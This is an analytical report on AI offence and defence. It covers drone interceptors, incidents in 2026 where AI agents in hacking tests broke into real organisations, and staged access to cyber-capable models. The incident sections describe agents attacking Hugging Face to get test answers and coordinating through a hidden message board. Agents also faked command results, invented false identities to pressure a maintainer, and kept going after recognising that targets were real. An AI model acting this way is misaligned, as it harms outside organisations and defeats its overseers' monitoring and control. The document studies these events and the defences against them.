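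### Whether larger numbers favour defence

Both sides are likely to build many more drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger numbers to favour the attacker in missile attacks on a warship, because the ship's interceptors would get in each other's way. For swarms of drones, they think it is "plausible but far from certain" that defence will eventually have the advantage.

Their reason is that defensive drones can hover near a target until needed, coordinate their movements closely, and fight several attackers one after another. A missile interceptor flies only once, at great speed, and either hits or misses. With enough drones, a defender might leave no gap for an attacking drone to slip through.

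Today's Ukrainian interceptors are somewhere between the two. Most destroy themselves along with their target, so each can stop only one attacker, as a missile does. But they are cheap enough for defenders to send several at each attacker. If each has an independent 60% chance of success, one interceptor per attacker lets through 40% of the drones, two let through 16%, and three 6.4%. Three cost $9,000 to $15,000, less than half the price of a Shahed. The real gain is smaller, because darkness or poor radar may make all three miss at once.

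Speed weakens this advantage. Suppose a faster drone cuts each interceptor's chance of success from 60% to 20%. A defender would then need about 12 interceptors per attacker, instead of three, to let only 7% of attackers through. Mukhina cites a Ukrainian charity's view that jet drones now behave like small cruise missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasons for optimism about swarms apply less as attacking drones get faster, unless defensive drones get faster too.

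Coverage is also a problem. One common interceptor has a range of about 25 kilometres, so it can cover nearly 2,000 square kilometres. Ukraine would need at least 300 such areas to cover the whole country, and considerably more to avoid gaps. It could probably afford that, but Russia can send hundreds of drones through the same area in one night. Defenders therefore need either a large reserve in every area or enough warning to move interceptors to where the attack is coming.

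Ballistic missiles remain the hardest to stop, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis would suggest. They travel at several kilometres per second, too fast for any interceptor drone, and the Modern War Institute says there is no cheap defence against them. Just Security, an online journal of security and law, reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. If defenders fire two at each incoming missile, a year's production can stop at most 300, and Iran launched 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night in October 2024.

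## AI agents that cause harm without being told to

An AI agent can do damage that nobody chose, often while working on a task its owner considers harmless. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a computer security exercise. One agent invented several false identities and used them to press a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that harm may come from capable agents that go beyond what people authorised, as well as from people who misuse AI deliberately.

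An agent like this can cause harm without a malicious owner, so the rarity of murderous people gives little protection against it. A company can also start a thousand copies of it almost as easily as one, while a sect leader may need years to recruit a thousand followers. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still outnumber them and command more resources, and so have the advantage if they acted together.

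Punishment does not deter an agent as it deters people, because an agent has no liberty or family to lose. Developers can make bad behaviour rarer by penalising it during training, but the model may learn to avoid it only in the situations that the training covered. The law can still deter the company that builds or runs the agent. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to test and monitor its agents, but it may not foresee everything they could do.

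### Small rates and large numbers

Suppose an AI agent does something harmful in one out of every million tasks it attempts. At a million tasks a day, that is one harmful act a day on average. If developers then make the agent a tenth as likely to cause harm, but people use it ten times as much, the average is still one a day.

| Harmful acts per run | 1 million runs a day | 10 million runs a day | 100 million runs a day |
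|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1 million | 1 a day | 10 a day | 100 a day |
| One in 10 million | 1 every 10 days | 1 a day | 10 a day |
| One in 100 million | 1 every 100 days | 1 every 10 days | 1 a day |

People do the same calculation for cars and aircraft. Flying became much safer even as the number of flights grew, so wider use doesn't have to cause more accidents if safety improves faster than use grows.

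### Break-ins during security tests

In the spring and summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. Developers run these tests to learn how good a model is at hacking, and they switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability. In a typical test, the model's task is to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

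| Developer | Outside systems reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Three companies | Reportedly no information taken |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Credentials taken and several hundred database records exposed at one; credentials taken at another |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Credentials and limited private data taken; some private test data made public |
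| Meta | One company | Reported changes to the company's internal systems |

The incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta all happened because an error in the set-up of tests provided by an outside firm, Irregular, left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that its instructions told Claude it had no internet access, so Claude took the real systems it found for part of the exercise. One imaginary company shared its name with a real website. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes the same coincidence in Google's case. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that Google's model reportedly retrieved nothing from the companies it entered. Meta also blamed Irregular's error, according to The Star's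 *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The claim that Meta's model altered the victim's systems comes from unnamed sources in the press.

Most of these break-ins relied on basic weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were the main exception, because they used previously unknown flaws to escape a test system that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were working on a very difficult set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. Most of them had already obtained the answers by cheating, so days of hacking gained them nothing on the test, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers.

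The models differed in how they responded to signs that a target was real. In all four runs that hit one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Google says its model also stopped. Anthropic says this may be a sign that more advanced models behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

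Later evidence about a rival developer's model, however, suggests that greater capability doesn't guarantee better conduct. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a September test with no real targets, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning, which let them keep believing the targets were imaginary, and their recklessness, or willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing, because a wrong setting explains how Claude reached the internet but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was on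 the internet.

People were slow to notice the incidents. Anthropic's earliest ones dated from April, but the company discovered them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The first two organisations it contacted had not detected the intrusions. OpenAI staff saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the alert that exposed the wider activity did not come until 19 July. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Fortune (2026) that she was surprised by how long detection took and by the lack of real-time monitoring.

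The developers have since changed how they test. OpenAI paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Anthropic built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to keep tests offline by default and to check that every task has a solution. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with its testing partner on changes. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's safeguards, including how it authorises weaker ones for tests.

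### Copies are not independent

The table of daily rates gives only averages. If a million runs are independent and produce an average of one harmful act a day, ten or more should happen on the same day about once in 25,000 years. Suppose instead that a hidden fault appears on one day in a thousand and makes 1,000 copies misbehave together. The average is still one harmful act a day, but a thousand happen at once every two or three years. An emergency team that could easily deal with one incident a day might fail completely if it faced a thousand at once.

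Copies of a model can fail together because they have the same parameters, and so the same habits. OpenAI's agents also influenced one another. The company had meant to keep most of them apart, but they found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software system. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings by the research groups METR and Redwood Research from the agents' records. Over a week in July, about 1,200 agents used this message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from one internal research model.

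Some agents followed others into doing things they had first questioned. One paused because its plan would damage a real company without authorisation, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of a model behave differently because each has seen different messages and has a different task, so the 700 agents should be counted as more than one attacker but fewer than 700.

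Defenders also benefit when agents are copies of the same model. OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible, which stopped every copy at once, whereas the police would have had to find and arrest 700 human hackers one by one. Developers can also fix a fault before they release a model. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to please an imaginary reviewer, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version.

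However, a correction has to address the cause of the problem. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software system after an outage and incidentally erased the message board, but the agents had created a new one by 8 July. A developer also cannot correct copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. It can publish a better version, but people can keep using the old one.

A shared fault can also lie outside the models. The errors in Irregular's tests affected several developers that compete with each other and train their models separately. The Record reported that Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem. Irregular later said it had fixed all the known issues, which presumably protected several developers at once.

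### What a cheating rate measures

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

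Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of about 1,300 agent records from the week of the Hugging Face attack, an agent had deliberately faked the result of a command. All the fakes that the investigators saw were easy-to-notice trials, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

| Test | What counted as misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks, December 2026 | Cheating | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
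| METR and Redwood Research, records of the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Faking the result of a command | More than 96 of about 1,300 records (over 7%) |
| AISI, hacking exercise with open internet, July 2026 | Unauthorised action against real people or organisations | 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) |
| Anthropic's review of past hacking tests, July 2026 | Breaking into a real organisation | 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%) |

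The last two rates differ almost two-thousandfold, although both come from hacking tests and mostly concern Anthropic's models. AISI deliberately left internet access open, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. In most of the runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude presumably never reached the internet. The choice of model matters too, as nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unauthorised actions, compared with one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

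Safeguards also change the rate. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during these hacking tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Multiplying any of these percentages by the number of people who use AI at work would therefore be a mistake.

Most cheating does little damage, so an agent's cheating rate also doesn't show how often it causes serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats in 1% of runs, that one in a thousand of those cheats affects someone else's systems, and that one in ten of those does serious damage. Serious harm then occurs in one run per million. A second agent that cheated half as often, but was ten times as likely to affect outsiders when it did, would cause serious harm five times as often despite its better score.

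The two rates are still connected. OpenAI names attempts to cheat as a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of the environment meant to confine it and attacked other companies' systems. It misbehaved more than the same model did before that training, and more than several models that Anthropic sells. This supports the view, quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), that minor cheating is a warning about how a model may behave when more is at stake. But we can't estimate from this how much serious harm to expect from a model that cheats 4% of the time.

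Tests can hardly measure very rare behaviour directly. If a harmful act never appears in 1,000 test runs, its true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about three million clean runs to show that the rate was below one in a million. An agent that people use a million times a day reaches that many runs in three days, so the public may see a rare failure before the testers do.

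A test result also depends on what the model believes. Anthropic thinks Claude might have treated real systems differently if it had been told in its instructions that it had internet access, and AISI can't be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A test can overstate the danger if the model does things it would not do at work because it believes it is in an exercise, or understate the danger if the model behaves better because it suspects it is being assessed.

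Harm may also stay low only because agents' attempts fail. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' 19 unauthorised actions, but it warns that several came close to causing harm. Avoiding harm in those cases depended on people's vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

### Whether good AI can stop dangerous AI

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that if one artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes dangerous, other AI systems may well fail to stop it. An AGI is, roughly, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In his argument, a single AGI that escapes control might be enough to cause harm, even if all the rest behave well.

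Causing damage can be easier than preventing it partly because well-behaved systems obey the law. A dangerous system could steal money, break into computers and copy itself onto them. A lawful defender would need the owners' permission or a court order to remove the copies, so it might have to wait even if it knew exactly where they were.

Trust also limits the use of AI for defense. An AI system defending a country against another capable AI system might need control of the country's power grid, communications or weapons. People would rightly hesitate to give any AI system this control, because a dangerous one could pretend to be helpful to get it. The owners of a defensive system must be more certain that it is safe if it needs more power.

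Defence also takes resources, including AI systems that their owners want to use for other things. A dangerous system, like any other attacker, may need to find only one gap in the defences. The surest protection would be to prevent anyone from building such a system, but that requires authority over other people's laboratories.

Byrnes therefore doubts that better computer security, international coordination or preparations for recovery would be enough. He is left with more extreme options. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, rely on a friendly AGI that they could no longer correct or switch off, or build an enormous defensive system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He thinks some of these may be technically possible, but that people are unlikely to carry them out and that mistakes in doing so could be disastrous.

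The main reply is that defenders would have far more AI systems and computing power. Companies and governments own the large data centres, whereas an escaped system would have to rent or steal what it used. Suppose defenders had 99% of the world's computing power for AI and the dangerous system had 1%. If both sides used their full share to search for software flaws, the defenders could search 99 times as hard and would probably find nearly everything the attacker did. But if the defenders used only 1% of their share for defence, the two sides would be about equal.

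The attack on Hugging Face gives the reply some support. Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents to detect and stop the intrusion, and had begun to contain the damage before it learned that the attackers were OpenAI's. It faced hundreds of agents, some of them running a model more capable than any OpenAI had released. However, the intruders had already taken data and credentials, and Hugging Face is a technology company with unusual expertise in AI. The world's defensive computing power does little for a victim who isn't using any of it, as the organisations that had not noticed Claude illustrate.

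Having more AI defenders is useful for finding flaws or watching networks, but much less useful in a pandemic, when testing and making vaccines take most of the time. If most of the defenders are copies of a few models, a single fault could disable many of them at once. An organisation could reduce this risk by using models from different developers to check each other, though the models may share faults if the developers train them in similar ways.

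The legal constraint Byrnes describes is real, but governments can loosen it. Police can already get warrants to seize computers, and governments could set up faster procedures for an escaped AI system. Lawful defenders can also ask a data centre's owner to switch off a machine, while an escaped system has to hide from that owner. In the incidents of 2026, the developers were legally allowed to stop their own agents and lost time mostly because they hadn't noticed the problem. AISI shut down its tests within an hour of the alarm, but the agents had already been active for three days. The law would be a greater obstacle if a system were running on thousands of strangers' computers in countries that do not cooperate, because defenders could find it and still have no right to interfere with it.

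## Giving defenders access to AI first

If a new AI model is good at both attack and defence, its developer can share it with defenders before anyone else. The defenders fix the weaknesses they can, and the developer widens access once fewer remain. OpenAI used a version of this policy, called *staged release*, in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce false news. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic applied the idea to cybersecurity in April 2026, when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to secure important software.

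### Who had Claude Mythos, and on what terms

The programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The partners were to use it for defensive work and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

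The partners used the model to find software flaws faster than people could fix them, and they also used it for other security work. According to Anthropic, it helped one partner, a bank, stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The programme's roughly 200 participants were at most one in a thousand of that group.

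A week later Anthropic released two new models at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it blocked work that would help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos 5, which was better at hacking.

In mid-June the US government interrupted the plan by barring foreign nationals from using either model, citing security concerns. Anthropic described the order as a directive to suspend all access. The government had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders again by 27 June (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*), and global access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June (Fortune, 2026). Defenders who had started to rely on Mythos 5 therefore lost it for part of a month that was meant to give them a head start.

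In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes without giving customers direct access to the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* explains the reasoning, which is that direct, unrestricted use poses the greatest danger, and that a tool limited to producing fixes or alerts is much harder to misuse. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

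Individuals could apply for direct access from 6 October, six months after the programme began. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Work allowed | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
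| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | The same for critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Applicants prove their identity, and Anthropic normally keeps records of what they do to check for misuse. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest level of access. From 15 December, even the lowest level will require login methods that resist phishing, which may exclude some of the small organisations that most need help.

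### How soon other models caught up

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had already come close. AISI tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and found that both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had moved ahead of GPT-5.5 by May. OpenAI also vets the people who want its models for security work, so its progress did not immediately give everyone the same ability.

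Open-weight models matter more for the length of the head start, because nobody vets their users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February on short hacking tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one from November 2025. One long attempt with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

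AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Epoch AI put that model roughly seven months ahead of the trend on about fifteen tests of hacking ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI seemed far behind in July, when its new model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government test. The best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

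Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, concludes that the model matches Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. The public could download a model with this level of ability about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and about seven months after it announced Mythos Preview.

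The comparison rests on few attempts. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference could easily be chance, though a large gap between the models would probably have shown up. No one was defending the simulated networks, so the test doesn't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

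Neither model could complete the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already completed. The leading developers had moved ahead again by the time the open model matched their June level.

### Why the lead keeps closing and reopening

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why both things happen at once. Developers spend money on chips, the chips perform calculations, and the calculations train a model. If *i* is the money spent on computation, *f_h* the function that turns money into calculations, and *f_a* the function that turns calculations into performance, then:

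**Performance = f_a(f_h(i))**

Better chips improve the first step, and better training methods improve the second. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The falling cost of training AI has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so the largest developers reach new abilities first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train and that the price halves every six months. A company with $250 million can afford to train one after a year, and a company with $1 million can after about five years. But a developer that still spends $1 billion can, after one year, train a model that would have cost $4 billion at the start.

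The largest developers' lead shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer now has little to gain by improving them. The lead grows if the largest developers raise their spending faster than everyone else or keep their best methods secret, and both have happened.

Publishing a model's weights lets other people get its capabilities sooner, because they don't have to pay for training. Someone who downloads Kimi pays only to run it. Thieves who copied a closed model's weights would have the same advantage, possibly before defenders had finished their work. The security requirements for Mythos users partly reduce the risk of theft or misuse through a partner.

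A developer's lead over attackers protects people if the developer notices the dangerous ability, a defence exists, and defenders can put it in place before attackers catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an advanced model that finds software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Even where performance has reached its limit, a large developer can still run more copies of a model than an attacker can.

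Defenders' lead protects people much less when a better model doesn't produce a better defence. A model that predicts protein shapes very well may still be unable to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model. A developer may also overlook a model's ability until customers discover it, and then attackers and defenders learn of it at the same time.

### How much a head start is worth

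The benefit depends on how fast defenders repair their systems compared with how soon attackers get the same tools. If the share of systems without a fix halves at a steady rate, then:

**Share still exposed = (1/2)^(length of head start ÷ halving time)**

Suppose that defenders get access to a model six months before comparable open-weight models come out, and that the share of systems left unfixed halves every two months. By then, one system in eight would still be exposed.

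| Time for the unfixed share to halve | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 6 months | Exposed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 2 months | 25% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 months | 50% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 63% | 50% | 25% |

Only the ratio of the head start to the repair time matters, so repairing twice as fast helps as much as doubling the head start. Defenders have more control over how fast they make repairs than over what Moonshot publishes.

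The assumption of steady halving is optimistic. If defenders spend the first two of the six months finding flaws and writing fixes, only four months remain for installing them, and 25% of systems are still exposed at the end. If a tenth of systems are too old to repair and the rest follow the original schedule, about 21% are still exposed. Attackers can also search for the systems that remain, so removing 87.5% of the targets may reduce the harm by less than 87.5%. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes users who are slow to install it less safe than before.

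The next table shows the same calculation for the groups that received Mythos models at different times. It uses mid-November as the release date of Kimi's weights and the same assumption that the unfixed share halves every two months.

| Group | Access began | Head start | Share of their own systems still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 or so organisations | 7 April | 7.3 months | 8% |
| About 150 more | 2 June | 5.5 months | 15% |
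| Business customers, through Claude Security | 21 August | 2.8 months | 38% |
| Individuals and other organisations that pass the checks | 6 October | 1.3 months | 63% |

These percentages illustrate the effect of waiting, and nobody has measured the true ones. When a company like Microsoft repairs its own software, it protects millions of customers, which narrows the gap between the groups somewhat. A small business doesn't need Mythos to install a Windows update. But such updates don't fix software written for that business alone, or a badly configured network.

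Some real repairs have also been slower than the table assumes. By early November, open-source maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A joint report by three security groups, which CyberScoop quotes, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

### Why the approach suits software better than biology

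Security researchers argued for decades over whether to publish the flaws they found. Most now tell the developer first and publish later, typically after 90 days, which is a limited form of early access for defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether AI researchers should also publish their findings eventually. They conclude that publishing often helps defenders in software, but that nobody should assume it does in AI research generally.

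Publishing information helps attackers only if they would not have found it anyway and can use it. It helps defenders if they have the resources to look for a solution, an effective solution exists, and they can spread it easily enough. Software usually meets the last two conditions, since one programmer can often correct a flaw and the developer can send the correction to a billion devices. A fix for a mechanical lock is harder to spread because someone has to visit every door.

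In biology, a defense may not exist, and deploying one is expensive. A paper that explains how to make a virus more contagious might help researchers begin work on a vaccine, but testing and manufacturing it would still take months. Cleaning the air in buildings works against unknown pathogens, but installing the equipment is slow. If a country equipped half of its remaining buildings every five years, 93% of them would still be unprotected after a six-month head start. Early access to a model that designs pathogens would therefore need to last years to help defenders as much as six months does in software, and a leak would do far more harm.

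Social manipulation is even harder to defend against, because people can't be updated the way software can. OpenAI used the delay in releasing GPT-2 partly to work on detecting machine-written text, and its detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. But the detector it launched in 2023 for newer models recognised only 26% of AI-written text, and OpenAI withdrew it within six months. Warnings can make people more careful, but they may also make them distrust genuine news.

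Some software is also slow to fix. A hospital scanner or a water company's pumps may run programs that no one can update without stopping the service. AI developers could base the length of defenders' head start on how long the slowest important users need to update their systems, though for some equipment that is a decade.

### The dispute over open models

Hendrycks and colleagues' *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments and companies widely share technology that favours defence, and withhold technology that both favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. The paper would withhold AI that can engineer biological weapons. It would also withhold AI that can attack critical infrastructure, because operators are slow to repair that infrastructure.

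The rule is easy to apply to an air filter or to instructions for a pathogen, but much harder to apply to a general model, which may help one person write a vaccine patent and another plan an attack. Mythos, for example, favours the defender when the target is a browser that updates itself overnight, but the attacker when it is an old power station.

Supporters of open models object that restricting access leaves small organisations exposed. Large companies had Mythos for months, while a local clinic had to rely on weaker public models and on other people's fixes. According to AISI, an organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and count on it not to change or disappear. For the $42 that a successful break-in costs an attacker, a small company could test its own network, if it had someone who could act on the result.

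Critics also object that restricting access concentrates power. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A company that chooses which banks and security firms get the best tools also influences which of them succeed. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and the events of June showed that a government can interrupt access for everybody. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work. That would reduce the company's power, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a defender.

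Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues raise a further objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that critics should judge the danger of an open model by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and existing tools. If 100 attacks a year would succeed without the model and 110 succeed with it, the marginal risk is ten attacks a year. They also ask how well existing defences cope and how easily society could strengthen them. They found that most studies of misuse at the time left out some of this analysis. In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open models, and recommended monitoring them.

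This is the right comparison, but people can misuse it by resetting the baseline with each release. If each new model raises successful attacks by 10% over the one before, every increase looks modest, yet ten of them multiply attacks by 2.6. The evidence has also changed since 2024, when no open model could take over even a small simulated network on its own. An organisation can loosen a restriction later if it proves mistaken, but it can't undo a release. Delaying a release therefore makes most sense where the possible harm is very large and permanent, and least sense where others are about to publish the same thing.

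The second case is now common in computer security. If Anthropic had kept Mythos from small organisations until 2027, their attackers would have had Kimi before those organisations had Mythos. A company that restricts its model only gains time until someone else publishes a similar one. According to Martin, the NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

Developers may be able to publish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data, with little effect on its other abilities. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it what it had missed, although it could still use such information when someone supplied it. This probably wouldn't work for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes mostly the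 same knowledge as writing a program.

### Defensive technology and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes changing which technologies get invented as well as who may use them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence. He calls this programme *d/acc*, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, secure hardware, encryption, and systems that let readers add corrections to misleading posts. He thinks free societies do better where defence is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and govern itself locally.

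His proposal is a form of Bostrom's differential technological development, but he wants to avoid remedies, such as universal surveillance, that give someone power over everybody else. An air filter, for example, protects the people in a room without anyone watching them. Unlike an access restriction, it also keeps working after the defenders' head start ends.

It is hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A model that finds software flaws protects developers who run it before attackers do, but endangers those who don't. A proof that a program has no memory errors is more clearly defensive, because it gives an attacker almost nothing to use. Defensive inventions also often lack buyers, as air filters do, so governments would probably have to pay for much of what Buterin wants.

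Vitalik Buterin doesn't think defensive technology would always be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considers what to do if very capable AI arrives within a few years, before the defences are ready. He suggests making users, and perhaps developers, legally liable for harm. If that fails, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Someone would have to control that power, so even this decentralised programme would depend on a central authority in an emergency.

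Resilience means reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue that resilience becomes more important as more companies build advanced models, because controlling all of them becomes less practical. They distinguish measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or repair the damage afterwards. To reduce the harm from attacks on a power network, a government might outlaw using AI for hacking, operators might separate their control systems from the internet, and hospitals might keep generators and fuel.

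In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the general spread of that ability an *adaptation buffer*. She argues that governments should use this time to prepare instead of trying to make it last for ever. On this view, Mythos Preview was most useful as a warning, because every organisation, including those that never got access, could see in April what attackers would be able to do by the end of the year.

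However, a warning doesn't give organisations the money to make repairs. They have for years neglected advice to make most of these preparations, and a seven-month deadline is short for a hospital that plans its spending annually. Resilience doesn't depend on guessing the right threat. A hospital that can work on paper for a week can survive an attack using an open model, a faulty update or a power cut, but that wouldn't be enough in a pandemic that fills every bed.
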